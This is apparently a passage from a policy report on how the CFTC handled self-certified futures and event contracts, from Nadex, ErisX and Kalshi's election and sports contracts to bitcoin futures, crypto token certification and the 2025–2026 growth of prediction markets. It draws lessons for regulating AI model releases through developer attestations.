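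Coinbase objected that the CFTC had not cited any exchange that abused the procedure by certifying non-compliant contracts. It also thought the new standard would leave little difference between certifying a contract and asking for approval. The CFTC responded with more detail about poor filings but did not name a contract that had broken the law. Still, if the filings had too little detail for staff to judge whether the contracts complied, the lack of known violations is weak evidence that they did.

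Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Amendments to Part 40*, saw the amendments as a "steady erosion" of self-certification. She argued that self-certification lets exchanges list new products quickly without lowering the legal standard, since a certified contract must obey the same law as an approved one. She feared that the CFTC would use the vague word "complete" to justify unreasonable stays and requests for information. She also asked why the CFTC would amend the regulation if, as it said, the exchanges' duties stayed the same.

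Her concern about stays applies more to rules than to new contracts. An inadequate explanation is a ground for staying a certified rule but not a new contract, and the CFTC had just refused to extend that ground to contracts. A stricter standard for explanations could therefore lead to more stays of rules. Her question about the purpose of the amendment is harder to dismiss. The CFTC said it was not changing the standard, but it also estimated that each product filing would take an extra hour and acknowledged that exchanges with incomplete filings would have more work. The amendment seems to have made an existing duty harder to ignore, without giving staff more time to check the explanations before trading starts.

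The 2024 wording of Regulation 40.2 was still in force on 11 August 2026, according to eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*. Newsroom America reported that the final rule of 4 December 2026 amends Regulation 40.11, which covers event contracts, and adds an appendix. The announcement mentioned no change to Regulation 40.2.

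## How often has the regulator blocked a certified contract?

From 2011 to 2025 the CFTC prohibited certified contracts twice, and a court overturned one of the prohibitions. Both concerned elections, and the CFTC issued them under the Special Rule, which applies only to event contracts. The agency has no similar power to prohibit a wheat or copper future based on its subject.

### What the Special Rule allows

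The Special Rule covers contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and any "similar" activity that the CFTC adds by regulation, though the CFTC has never added one. A contract on a listed activity is legal unless the agency finds it contrary to the public interest, and the agency does not have to consider the question. Quintenz (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz on ErisX RSBIX NFL Contracts*, pointed out that even a contract on an assassination could trade lawfully if the CFTC made no such finding.

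Regulation 40.11, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 to apply the Special Rule, is stricter on its face. It bans every event contract that "involves, relates to, or references" a listed activity, without mentioning a public interest finding. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC wrote that it had never applied this ban automatically, because doing so would conflict with the statute. Both times it prohibited contracts, it made a separate public interest finding. Quintenz thought the regulation was invalid because it did not match the statute.

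If a contract may involve a listed activity, the CFTC can open a 90-day review. It must announce the review on its website and ask the exchange to suspend listing or trading. By the end of the review it must approve or prohibit the contract, unless the exchange requests or agrees to an extension.

The CFTC acknowledged in 2026 that the Commodity Exchange Act does not oblige an exchange to comply with the request to suspend. People may therefore trade a contract for weeks before the agency finds it contrary to the public interest, and a prohibition would then end their positions early.

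### Nadex's election contracts

On 19 December 2011, the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) certified 14 yes/no contracts on the 2012 elections. Four were on which party would hold a majority in each chamber of Congress, and ten were on whether a particular candidate would become president. The CFTC (2012) opened a review in early January, asked Nadex to suspend the contracts and invited public comments for 30 days. It prohibited the contracts on 2 April, the last day of the review.

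The agency treated "gaming" as another word for gambling, and compared buying one of the contracts to betting on an election. To explain why the contracts were contrary to the public interest, it brought back the economic purpose test that Congress had repealed in 2000, arguing that Congress had meant to restore it for event contracts. It concluded that nobody could reasonably use the contracts for hedging, because the economic consequences of an election are too unpredictable. It also feared that the contracts could damage the integrity of elections. In 2026 the CFTC said its 2012 reasoning about the old test was incorrect.

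Treasury & Risk's *CFTC Bars Election Derivatives* (2012) reported that Nadex maintained its contracts met all the legal criteria. The company said traders could have used them to take a position on what the election would mean for tax policy. It also pointed out that the CFTC already allowed political contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research market run by the University of Iowa. CFTC staff had agreed in the early 1990s not to recommend action against that market, provided it limited how much each trader could risk. But two days after the order, Nadex (2012) gave notice that it would withdraw the rule changes it had filed for the contracts.

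### ErisX's football contracts

In December 2020 the exchange ErisX certified three contracts on National Football League games. They copied common sports bets on which team would win, by how many points, and how many points the teams would score in total. ErisX planned to admit only large commercial traders, such as licensed bookmakers and stadium owners, and professional firms that would quote them prices. A bookmaker that had taken too many bets on one team could use the contracts to reduce its risk. Licensed bookmaking had become possible in much of the country only after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against state-authorised sports betting.

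The CFTC (2020) opened a review on 23 December and asked ErisX not to list the contracts in the meantime. ErisX withdrew its certification on 22 March 2021, one day before the deadline. By then the CFTC was clearly going to reject the contracts, according to the Federalist Society's *A Conversation with Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz*.

The public knows about the planned prohibition mainly because Quintenz described it three days later. Staff had drafted an order, and the commissioners were voting on it in turn, starting with the most junior. ErisX withdrew hours before the voting could finish. The draft found that the contracts involved gaming, that the evidence did not show they were useful for hedging, and that they might promote sports gambling.

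Quintenz would have voted against the order. He thought the Special Rule was unconstitutional because Congress had given the agency no guidance on when to review a contract or what "public interest" meant. He also objected that the withdrawal would keep the order secret. He called this "secret agency law" because staff could apply the order's reasoning in private talks with other exchanges, and nobody outside could examine or challenge it.

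Another commissioner, Dan Berkovitz, defended the result on different grounds in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Related to Review of ErisX Certification* (2021). He was willing to allow sports contracts that helped businesses hedge, but found ErisX's evidence too weak. The trade association for licensed bookmakers had told the CFTC that some of its members expected little use for the contracts.

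Berkovitz also thought that shutting out the public would violate the core principles on impartial access and competition. Bookmakers could have traded with one another at market prices, while their customers still had to accept the bookmakers' odds. If he was right, ErisX's certification that its contracts complied with the core principles was wrong on a point unrelated to gaming.

### Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress

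Kalshi, an exchange the CFTC licensed in 2020, certified contracts on 12 June 2023 on which party would control the House of Representatives or the Senate. To limit conflicts of interest, Kalshi barred candidates, campaign staff, employees of major polling organisations and their immediate families from trading.

The CFTC opened a review on 23 June, although two of its five commissioners thought the contracts involved none of the listed activities. On 22 September it prohibited them, with one commissioner dissenting and another abstaining. It again equated gaming with gambling, and reasoned that buyers would be staking money on a contest between other people. It also reasoned that trading the contracts would be unlawful activity because many states ban betting on elections. On the public interest, it found that control of a chamber has no economic effects direct enough to hedge, and that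 the contracts could reward people for spreading misinformation.

Kalshi sued in the federal trial court in Washington, where Judge Jia Cobb overturned the order on 12 September 2024 in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024). The decision depended on the meaning of two words that the Act does not define.

One was "gaming". Cobb concluded from dictionary definitions that it meant playing games, or playing games for stakes. An election is not a game, even if people sometimes call it a contest. Cobb criticised the CFTC for taking its definition from laws about gambling and betting, since the Special Rule uses neither word. She also noted that the agency had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, which are a contest too.

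The other disputed term was "involve". According to the CFTC, a contract involved gaming if trading it amounted to gaming. Cobb found that this reading did not work for the rest of the list, because trading a contract can never amount to war or assassination. She concluded that the event itself must relate to the listed activity. The agency's reading would also have let it review every event contract, because they all stake money on an uncertain event, which is how many states define gambling. That would have undone the change Congress made in 2000.

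Cobb did not decide whether the contracts were bad for the public. She acknowledged the CFTC's concern about elections but had "no occasion" to consider it, because the contracts fell outside the list.

The CFTC was also unlucky with the timing. When the two sides first wrote their briefs, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, before Cobb ruled, so she interpreted the statute herself. The CFTC could still have asked her to give some weight to its experience, but it did not.

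The CFTC appealed. The appeals court refused to block the contracts in the meantime, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Place Your Bets for Now* (2024) reported, so Kalshi could offer them before the November election. The prohibition had kept them off the market for almost a year. In May 2025 the court closed the case at the CFTC's request.

### An exchange that refused to stop

Nadex, by then trading as Crypto.com, certified two sports contracts on 19 December 2024 and opened them for trading four days later. One depended on which team would win a championship and the other, according to the Congressional Research Service, on which hometown would host the winner's celebration.

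The CFTC (2025) opened a review of Crypto.com's Super Bowl contracts on 14 January 2025 and asked the company to suspend trading. Crypto.com refused and kept the contracts open in all 50 states, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CFTC Puts Crypto.com Super Bowl Contracts on Review, Seeks Pause* (2025). The company argued that the review contradicted recent court rulings and that the CFTC should have left the matter to the incoming administration.

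Crypto.com then withdrew both filings and certified a new sports contract, as BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto.com, Kalshi's Super Bowl Wagers Probed by US Regulator* (2025) reported in February. It was unclear then whether the original 90-day review, which was due to end on 14 April, would continue. The Congressional Research Service reports only that the CFTC took no action to bar the contracts. It adds that, as of June 2026, the agency had opened no such reviews under its new leadership, even as sports contracts multiplied.

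The Kalshi judgment does not explain this restraint. Cobb had written that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl could count as gaming, because football is a game, so the CFTC could still have reviewed them and decided whether they were contrary to the public interest.

### Film futures, approved and then banned

In March 2010, shortly before Congress created the Special Rule, an exchange called Media Derivatives took the slower route of asking the CFTC to approve futures and yes/no options on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. Film studios raised concerns, and Congress held a hearing on such contracts while the application was pending.

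The CFTC approved the contracts in June. It found that they would be hard to manipulate, partly because an independent company with an interest in accurate figures would collect the revenue data. The exchange required anyone with a large position who also controlled a film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens to tell it about those decisions. Studios that traded on their own films had to keep their traders separate from the staff who knew the numbers. The CFTC also found that the contracts could be used for hedging, although the law no longer required it to check.

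A month later, Congress banned futures on box-office receipts in the Dodd-Frank Act, and Media Derivatives' contracts never traded. The legal definition of a commodity now excludes only onions and box-office receipts.

Prior approval gave the public a reasoned official finding on manipulation, which a certified contract does not normally receive. It did not protect the exchange from politicians who disliked the product, and Congress banned it in one sentence. That ban succeeded where the CFTC's attempt to ban election contracts failed, because it named the product.

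### Two prohibitions in about 2,200 contracts

The Congressional Research Service's yearly figures on new event contracts allow a rough estimate of how rarely the regulator has prohibited one. The number of new listings jumped in 2021 and again in 2025, and stayed roughly level in between.

| Period | New event contracts, estimated | Prohibition orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2020 | 50 | 1 (Nadex) |
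| 2021–2024 | 520 | 1 (Kalshi, later overturned) |
| 2025 | 1,600 | 0 |

That makes one order for roughly every 1,100 contracts, or one for every 285 excluding 2025. Both figures depend heavily on counting orders rather than blocked contracts, since a single order can cover many contracts. Nadex's filing contained 14, nearly three times as many as exchanges listed in an average year at the time. If each of those 14 is counted separately, the CFTC blocked about a fifth of the event contracts that exchanges tried to offer between 2011 and 2020.

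The CFTC reviewed contracts more often than it prohibited them. It opened at least five reviews, including the four described above and one of earlier political contracts by Kalshi. The court record in the Kalshi case cites Commissioner Caroline Pham's August 2022 dissent from that review. Two of the five reviews ended in prohibitions, and none is known to have ended in an approval. The CFTC seems to have opened reviews mainly when it was already inclined to prohibit the contract, so an exchange could take the opening of one as a warning.

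There is even less evidence that the agency has used its other means of stopping a certified contract. In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC mentioned its power to stay a listing but cited no instance of using it, nor any false-certification case over an event contract. This omission does not prove that neither has ever happened, but a well-known precedent would have been an obvious example to cite.

### Sound certifications or a weak power?

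The numbers may be low because most certifications were sound and exchanges dropped the weak ones after talking to staff. The ErisX case fits this explanation. Berkovitz, who had no objection in principle to sports contracts, found serious faults in the filing, and the exchange withdrew it without a formal order. Other exchanges may have abandoned contracts before filing anything. Nobody can count these cases, because the talks are private.

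Private pressure can also stop good contracts. Quintenz imagined an exchange listing a contract in March 2020 on whether restaurants in California and New York could serve customers indoors within a year. Restaurants could have used it to insure against a long lockdown. He suggested that the CFTC's unpublished reasoning might be why no exchange had offered one.

The small number of prohibitions is a poor sign of sound certifications for a more basic reason. In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC describes the Special Rule as a limited power over contracts that otherwise comply with the law. A prohibition therefore means that the agency objected to the contract's subject, not that the exchange had misjudged how easily traders could manipulate the price. That judgment is the part of a certification that most resembles an AI developer's safety claim, and the record of prohibitions shows almost nothing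 about how often exchanges got it wrong.

The alternative explanation is that the CFTC's power to block contracts was too narrow and its decisions too easy to overturn. The Kalshi case supports this for election contracts, but not for sports contracts, which the agency had the power to block and chose not to. The Congressional Research Service dates the change in the CFTC's attitude to the 2024 presidential election and the new leadership that followed.

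The order of events suggests that the two explanations are connected. Nadex, ErisX and Kalshi all kept their contracts off the market during review when the CFTC asked, although the law did not require it. Four months after Kalshi won in court, Crypto.com refused the same request, citing recent rulings. Informal pressure probably worked as long as exchanges believed the CFTC could win a formal case. One court defeat and an approaching change of government were enough to weaken that pressure.

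### The cost of an undefined word

When the CFTC was writing Regulation 40.11, a commenter urged it to define "gaming". The agency agreed that the term needed clarification, but said it was "not susceptible to easy definition" and chose to decide case by case. Thirteen years later, a judge used a dictionary to help define the word, and the CFTC lost its most important case under the Special Rule.

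The CFTC had a safer option under the Special Rule, which allowed it to add similar activities to the list by regulation. It could have proposed adding election betting before any exchange filed a contract. A court might still have questioned whether elections resemble war or gaming, but the CFTC would have made its argument openly and in advance, instead of stretching the meaning of an existing word to cover a product it already wanted to stop.

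A law on AI safety could have the same problem, although this is an inference from a financial case. Suppose the law lets an official block any model that gives "meaningful assistance" to someone making a biological weapon. A developer certifies that its model does not. The official runs a study in which the model helps novices correct their laboratory mistakes, and orders the developer to withdraw it. The developer sues, arguing that "assistance" means supplying information that is not already public. If the court agrees, it may rule against the official without considering the study's results, even if the official is right about the danger. Cobb likewise never ruled on whether Kalshi's contracts threatened elections.

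The dispute would also take time. Fifteen months passed between Kalshi's certification and the judgment. The public was not exposed to the contracts during that period, because Kalshi waited and the CFTC then prohibited them. An AI developer might refuse to wait, as Crypto.com did.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by defining the danger with a measure such as how much more often novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help. The definition would need regular revision, since a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones today may not do so in two years. A rule's assumptions can quickly become outdated, as happened with sports betting, which was illegal in most of the United States when Congress wrote the Special Rule but had been legalised by half the states by 2021.

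An agency that can easily update a definition can also easily weaken it. In 2024 the CFTC proposed a definition of gaming that included elections. In 2026, under new leadership, it withdrew that proposal and put forward a definition that excluded them, in the rulemaking it completed on 4 December, according to Newsroom America.

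## What happened when exchanges certified cryptocurrency futures?

Bitcoin futures strained self-certification several years before prediction markets did. The CFTC could not use the Special Rule to prohibit bitcoin futures because the rule covers only event contracts. Some of the firms that would have to share any losses thought the futures were dangerous.

On 1 December 2017, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Cboe Futures Exchange each certified a bitcoin futures contract, and the Cantor Exchange certified binary options on bitcoin. Bitcoin, a digital currency that no government issues, gained 1,375 percent in value in 2017, according to an estimate that the CFTC's then chair cited in *Remarks of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo to the ABA Derivatives and Futures Section Conference* (2018).

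The CFTC had classed bitcoin as a commodity since 2015, which gave it authority over bitcoin futures. It could also prosecute fraud and manipulation in the spot market, the platforms where people buy and sell bitcoin itself, but it did not supervise those platforms. This mattered because the futures settled in cash, so when a contract expired, a spot market price determined who owed money to whom, and nobody delivered any bitcoin. CME had created its own reference rate for this purpose, while Cboe used the price from an auction on Gemini, a cryptocurrency platform. A trader who could distort either price when a contract expired could profit from the futures.

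Lee Reiners of Duke University asks in *Self-Certification* (2022) whether a contract can be hard to manipulate when people often manipulate the asset behind it. Reiners quotes Amir Zaidi, the CFTC's head of market oversight, who said in January 2018 that traders could manipulate any spot market, including those for gold and silver, and that the legal test was narrower and concerned the futures contract itself. The distinction is reasonable, since a settlement price based on many trades can be hard to move even if some of the trades are suspect. But an exchange needs good data to judge whether its own settlement price is hard to move, and CME and Cboe had to get theirs from platforms that no federal agency supervised.

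### Months of talks before a one-day filing

The exchanges had to give the CFTC only one business day's notice, but they gave it far more. On the day of the filings, the CFTC (2017) announced that staff had held "rigorous discussions" with Cboe over four months and with CME over six weeks, and had called Cantor many times. According to Rosen (2018), Julie Winkler of CME later told a CFTC advisory committee that the exchange had looked at the product for nearly two years and kept in close contact with staff throughout.

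All three exchanges showed draft terms to CFTC staff before filing. At the staff's request, they agreed to change the design and settlement of their contracts, and CME also agreed to change its margin. In a background paper of 4 January 2018, the CFTC (2018) called this process "heightened review" and said it expected any exchange with a similar product to go through it.

Six of its seven elements gave officials a better view of trading. The exchanges would:

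- require reports on any trader whose position reached a threshold of five bitcoins or less
- arrange to get data on trades and traders from the spot platforms
- monitor spot prices for unusual movements
- investigate when necessary, down to individual trades
- coordinate regularly with CFTC staff and give them settlement data on request
- time their launches so that staff could follow trading minute by minute.

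The clearing houses also required a large deposit, setting initial margin at 47 percent for CME's contract and 44 percent for Cboe's, more than ten times the rate for CME's corn futures. With bitcoin at $12,000, someone buying one bitcoin's worth of CME futures had to deposit about $5,640, so the price could fall by almost half before the loss exceeded the deposit.

Giancarlo described the exchanges' cooperation as voluntary and the set of steps as unprecedented in scope. The CFTC also insisted that the process was "not a Commission approval". Traders could easily have mistaken it for one, since officials had spent months on the contracts and then published a list of the improvements they had obtained.

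CFTC Commissioner Rostin Behnam thought the agency had created a confusing mixture of certification and approval. In *Remarks of Commissioner Rostin Behnam before the FIA/SIFMA Asset Management Group* (2018), he considered the overall approach proportionate to the risk, but said it had "muddled the record" and left the public uninformed. He would have preferred the voluntary approval procedure, with a decision by the whole Commission, but that procedure had a practical weakness because the exchanges had to choose it themselves. At least one member of the advisory committee said the exchanges had seemed to be heading for approval until they abruptly certified.

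### Why the CFTC said it could not refuse

The CFTC said it could stay a certified contract only on limited grounds, such as a false statement in the certification, and that "no such grounds were evident". In practice, it also could not hold up the launch for a public hearing, because the exchanges could have started trading before anyone convened one. The longer review for systemically important clearing houses gave it no way to delay the launch either, because the CFTC had not found that so small a market would materially affect their risks, and the procedure did not apply to Cboe's contracts.

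The CFTC's practical argument for not blocking bitcoin futures was that spot trading would have continued anyway without federal surveillance, whereas the certified contracts came with agreements to share data. This argument has some force, but it would justify a derivative on almost any unsupervised market. It also doesn't explain why trading had to begin in December instead of after a few months of public discussion.

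The exchanges probably made so many concessions, even though the CFTC could not refuse the contracts, partly because it had power over related matters. It said it could make the clearing houses increase their margin if it found the amount inadequate, and it supervised the exchanges continuously. CME and Cboe would also need to deal with the same officials over their next products. An exchange that ignored staff over bitcoin might have launched a few weeks sooner but had more difficulty with the agency later.

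The informal talks therefore accomplished what the formal review window could not. A short review window for AI models might be tolerable if developers brought their test plans and draft results to officials months before release, but that inference is drawn from firms that had a long relationship with their regulator to protect. A developer that needs no licence and expects no further dealings with the agency has less reason to cooperate. Outsiders also cannot tell from private talks which changes officials asked for and did not get.

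### The firms that would share the losses

Thomas Peterffy, chairman of the broker Interactive Brokers, objected two weeks before the exchanges filed. In *Dangers of Clearing Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Derivatives in Same Clearing Organization* (2017), an open letter to Giancarlo, he argued that nobody could set a reasonable margin for bitcoin futures. A buyer could deposit the full price, which is the most they can lose, but a seller's losses have no limit because the price can keep rising.

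Peterffy thought daily limits on price moves would not solve this. If the price hit the upper limit day after day, there would be little or no trading, and sellers could not close their positions while their losses grew. He pointed to the runaway silver market of the 1980s as an example. If the losses ruined sellers and then their brokers, the clearing house would turn to its other members to cover them, including members that had refused to handle bitcoin. Peterffy wanted the CFTC to require a separate clearing system for cryptocurrency, so that a crash there could not spread to contracts on shares or farm goods.

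FIA, whose members included 64 clearing firms, made a similar complaint a few days after the filings. Its chief executive wrote in *Open letter to CFTC chairman Giancarlo regarding the listing of cryptocurrency derivatives* (Lukken, 2017) that one-day certification suited standardised products but made no allowance for unusual or risky ones. He understood that the exchanges had not consulted all the relevant risk committees. He also thought there should have been a public discussion of a separate guarantee fund, or of making the exchanges put more of their own capital at risk before the clearing members had to pay.

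Competition between the exchanges made consultation harder. The head of one clearing firm said in *FCMs demand self-certification overhaul after bitcoin debacle* that the launch "did feel like an arms race" between Cboe and CME. The law required neither exchange to wait for comments, and one that paused to consult its clearing members would have risked letting its rival open first.

The CFTC replied in January that clearing members could look after their own interests by declining to trade bitcoin futures, demanding higher margins from their customers and taking part in the clearing houses' risk committees. Peterffy had already explained in his November letter why the first two would not protect them. Taking part in the risk committees could help only if the committees had a chance to discuss the product before launch.

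The CFTC said it had no legal authority to require the separate funds that clearing members were asking for. In a fact sheet issued on the day of the filings, the CFTC (2017) added that staff had not found widespread support for the idea among the market participants they heard from.

The exchanges denied failing to consult. According to SIFMA's *CFTC MRAC Meeting* (2018), a trade association's summary of the advisory committee meeting on 31 January, Winkler said CME had held hundreds of meetings and conversations with clients. Dale Michaels of the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which cleared Cboe's contract, said OCC's risk committee had discussed a separate fund before the launch. Ed Pla of the bank UBS, speaking for FIA's clearing members, described "only minimal and informal discussions" with them in *Opening Statement of Ed Pla* (2018).

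Both accounts may be accurate. An exchange designing a contract naturally talks to the customers who want to trade it, while the clearing firms that guarantee those trades may have different interests. FIA (2018) reported that Citi, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan were among the clearing firms that complained about the lack of consultation.

These were some of the largest financial companies in the world, with their own trade association and access to the regulator, yet they had no formal way to be heard before trading began. People who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model are harder to identify and usually have no contract with its developer. If an AI law copied the certification procedure for new contracts, these people would have no way to be heard. A modest remedy would be to require developers to include objections from outside testers, their own safety staff and others exposed to the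 risk when they file an attestation.

### A promise to consult

Giancarlo accepted part of the criticism. In January 2018 he asked staff to add an eighth element to the review, under which exchanges would disclose how they had gathered and dealt with the views of interested parties, including trading and clearing firms. In May, CFTC staff set out their expectations more fully in *Advisory with respect to Virtual Currency Derivative Product Listings* (2018).

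The advisory covered surveillance of the spot market, coordination with CFTC staff, reports on large traders, consultation and the clearing house's risk management. Staff expected an exchange to ask for views before listing a contract. They suggested approaching clearing members that did not intend to handle the product, since those firms could still give useful advice about the risks. They also said an exchange should consider telling the CFTC about any substantial objections and how it had responded.

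Staff said that if they could not confirm that a contract complied with the law and the exchange went ahead anyway, they might put their concerns in writing, publish them and send them to other regulators. Publication would not stop trading, but it would warn traders and clearing members when bad publicity would hurt the exchange most. An AI regulator with no power to block a release could do the same.

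Staff described the advisory as guidance, not a compliance checklist. In *Statement of Commissioner Behnam on Staff Advisory With Respect to Virtual Currency*, Behnam (2018) noted that it did not change the regulatory process. He thought such changes needed a formal Commission decision after public comment. Staff withdrew the advisory on 28 March 2025, effective immediately. The CFTC (2025) cited staff's experience with such products and the market's growth and maturity. Because the promise to consult clearing members rested on staff guidance, staff could end it without a vote or public consultation.

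### Were the fears borne out?

The disaster that Peterffy feared does not appear to have happened. Before the launch, CFTC staff estimated from several stress scenarios, including price moves of 100 percent in either direction, that defaults would have no significant effect on a clearing house. Two months after the filings, a CFTC official told the advisory committee that no risk concern had yet required staff to discuss changes with a clearing house. In the May advisory, staff wrote that self-certification had "worked well". Smaller losses may have occurred, but a loss large enough to reach the shared guarantee funds would have fallen on the firms that had complained, and they would have had good reason to publicise it.

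The market's small size helped limit potential losses. Giancarlo reported that on 12 January 2018 traders held futures on 6,290 bitcoins at CME and 4,901 at Cboe, together worth about $135 million. CME's main crude oil future was more than a thousand times larger. If the price of bitcoin had doubled overnight and every seller had defaulted, the sellers would have owed about $134 million. Margin at the initial rates would have covered about $61 million of that, leaving about $73 million uncovered across two clearing houses. By comparison, Interactive Brokers alone had more than $3.8 billion in regulatory capital.

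Nobody could have known beforehand that trading would start so modestly, so the outcome is little evidence of what would have happened if bitcoin futures had quickly become as popular as oil futures. It does suggest that high margins and a slow start can limit the harm from a mistaken certification. Pla conceded that proper consultation might well have led to the same result, though he thought it would have given the market more confidence.

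The record on manipulation is less reassuring. In June 2022 the CFTC sued Gemini, whose auction supplied the settlement price for Cboe's futures contract. According to Reiners, the complaint alleged that Gemini had made false or misleading statements to the agency, or left out important facts, in connection with the certification. In one auction in December 2016, one participant allegedly accounted for about 70 percent of the volume by trading with itself. The CFTC also alleged that, to increase trading, Gemini had arranged cheap, unsecured loans and undisclosed special fees for some customers.

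These allegations concern Gemini's auction and what Gemini told officials, and do not establish that anyone manipulated the futures. If the allegations are correct, they expose a serious weakness in the review. The suspicious auction took place a year before Cboe filed, but four months of talks with the exchange did not reveal it in time. The CFTC had found no grounds for a stay partly because nobody had shown it a false statement. It took another four and a half years to bring a case, which it brought against the exchange's supplier rather than the exchange that signed the certificate.

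An AI developer could be in Cboe's position if it attested in good faith that a model is safe, relying on tests by a contractor that concealed its failures. Officials who talked only to the developer would not learn of the concealment, so they would also need a right to question the contractor.

### Certifying the tokens themselves

Lawmakers have since considered letting crypto platforms certify the tokens they sell, in addition to futures based on them. Christy Goldsmith Romero, then a CFTC commissioner, warned against this after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Reuters' *U.S. CFTC Commissioner Warns Of Risks If Crypto Firms Self-certify* reported her concern that it would allow "regulatory arbitrage", in which a company picks the regulator that suits it. Some tokens are probably securities, which fall under the SEC, the stock market regulator. A platform that certified such a token to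 the CFTC could avoid the SEC's rules.

Her warning came while Congress was working on crypto legislation. One 2022 bill, the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, would have let platforms certify tokens under a slower procedure than the one for futures. As Reiners describes it, a token new to all registered platforms could not trade for 30 business days. The CFTC could then impose a stay of up to 90 days on the same grounds it can use to stay an exchange's rule change, such as novelty. It could also ask for public comments during the stay and later remove tokens from sale.

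This would have given officials most of what they lacked for bitcoin futures. Reiners still feared that platforms would abuse certification, because they profit from listing as many tokens as possible and could overwhelm the CFTC with filings. He doubted that its staff would examine and understand the code behind each token, and he listed mandatory approval as one alternative.

Reiners also described a system in New York that falls between these two. A licensed company there can certify new coins only after it creates a review policy suited to its business and customers. Once three unrelated companies have obtained approval for the same use of a coin, including through self-certification, the state's financial regulator prepares to add it to a list of coins that any licensed company may offer for that use. The regulator can therefore be strict about unfamiliar coins without repeatedly reviewing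 familiar ones.

An exchange that certifies a futures contract with the CFTC can still face objections from the SEC. The exchange Bitnomial filed a certification with the CFTC for futures on XRP, a token associated with the company Ripple Labs. The SEC regarded the contracts as security futures, over which it also had authority. Bitnomial sued the SEC in October 2024. According to Katten, the law firm that represented Bitnomial, the SEC's position forced the exchange to either abandon the contract or risk an enforcement action.

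No court resolved the question. Keely's *Bitnomial Drops SEC Challenge Amid Ripple Dismissal Buzz* (2025) reported that the exchange dropped its suit on 19 March 2025, after Ripple announced that the SEC was no longer pursuing claims that XRP was a security. Bitnomial then launched the futures, as Markets Media's *Bitnomial Launches First CFTC-Regulated XRP Futures in US* (2025) reported two days later. The SEC had held up a certified contract for at least five months, although CFTC rules would have let it trade the day after certification.

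The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, the main crypto bill of 2025 and 2026, would use certification to draw the boundary between the agencies. The version the House passed in 2025 includes a procedure for certifying that a blockchain, the shared record on which a token depends, is "mature". According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), certification would move the token from the SEC's jurisdiction to the CFTC's. A wrong certification could therefore put a token under the wrong regulator, which was Goldsmith Romero's worry.

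The Clarity Act stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributed the defeat to opposition from Democrats and a handful of Republicans. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026), the motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, and the bill was still pending on 22 October.

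## What happened when certified event contracts multiplied?

CFTC staff could spend months on bitcoin futures because only three exchanges had filed for them. But exchanges certified so many event contracts that staff had little time for any one of them, and sports contracts became a large business before the agency had decided whether they were in the public interest.

### From five contracts a year to 1,600

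The CFTC licensed its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004, but exchanges listed only about five event contracts a year before 2021. In 2025 they listed roughly 1,600, or more than six every working day. By comparison, CFTC staff reviewed four to five product filings a day across all derivatives in the 2022 fiscal year. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, because one filing can cover several contracts.

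A large share of the $25 billion or more traded in 2025 seems to have come late in the year. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, cites figures from the CFTC's final rule of 4 December. In December 2025, customers traded about $6 billion in sports contracts through 1.55 million accounts, or close to $3,900 per account. They traded another $545 million in combination contracts, which pay only if several outcomes all occur.

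Clearing firms had less to fear from this growth than from bitcoin futures. Many event contracts are fully collateralised, meaning that before the trade each side deposits the most it can lose. If "Yes" costs $0.60, the buyer deposits $0.60 and the other side deposits $0.40. Together these cover the $1 payout, so neither side can default and the clearing house is protected. Full collateral probably also removed the critics with the most money and the best lawyers, since large banks have little reason to complain about a contract that cannot cost them anything. The remaining risks fall on customers who lose their deposits and on people outside the market, such as an athlete whom a gambler tries to bribe.

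Meanwhile the CFTC was losing staff, and from September 2025 it had a single commissioner.

### Sports contracts that nobody approved

Kalshi certified its own sports contracts early in 2025, soon after Crypto.com refused to suspend its Super Bowl contracts. The CFTC asked questions about both companies' contracts but prohibited neither. By August 2026, sports accounted for more than 80 percent of the billions of dollars traded each week on Kalshi, according to NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026). Robinhood and other brokers had begun offering event contracts to their customers.

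No official had found that these contracts were hard to manipulate or good for the public, and the law did not require such a finding.

A product also becomes harder to remove once it has traded for long enough. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC said that under a prohibition, the exchange would lose a product it had paid to develop, and traders would lose a contract they may have built a strategy around. Both losses would have been close to zero on the day Kalshi first certified a sports contract. By the end of that year, more than a million people had traded such contracts.

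### What a federal certificate leaves to the courts

A bookmaker needs a licence in each state where it takes bets, and often pays heavy state taxes. An exchange that certifies a contract on the same game offers it nationwide under federal law. State regulators responded with cease-and-desist orders and lawsuits, and the exchanges sued them in return.

The CFTC argues that its exclusive jurisdiction over trading on licensed exchanges displaces state gambling law. It points out that states spent decades trying to apply their gambling laws to futures trading, and that Congress created a national regulator in 1974 partly to end this. The states reply that Congress never meant to turn sports betting into a federal matter.

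Courts have disagreed about whether states can regulate event contracts. In August 2025 a federal judge in Maryland refused to protect Kalshi from that state's regulators. Crypto.com lost in Nevada and appealed. But in 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in Kalshi's case against New Jersey officials that the Act "grants the CFTC exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts". The CFTC quotes this passage in its proposal.

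In February 2026 the agency also filed a brief supporting Crypto.com's appeal in the Nevada case, 13 months after it had asked the company to stop trading its Super Bowl contracts.

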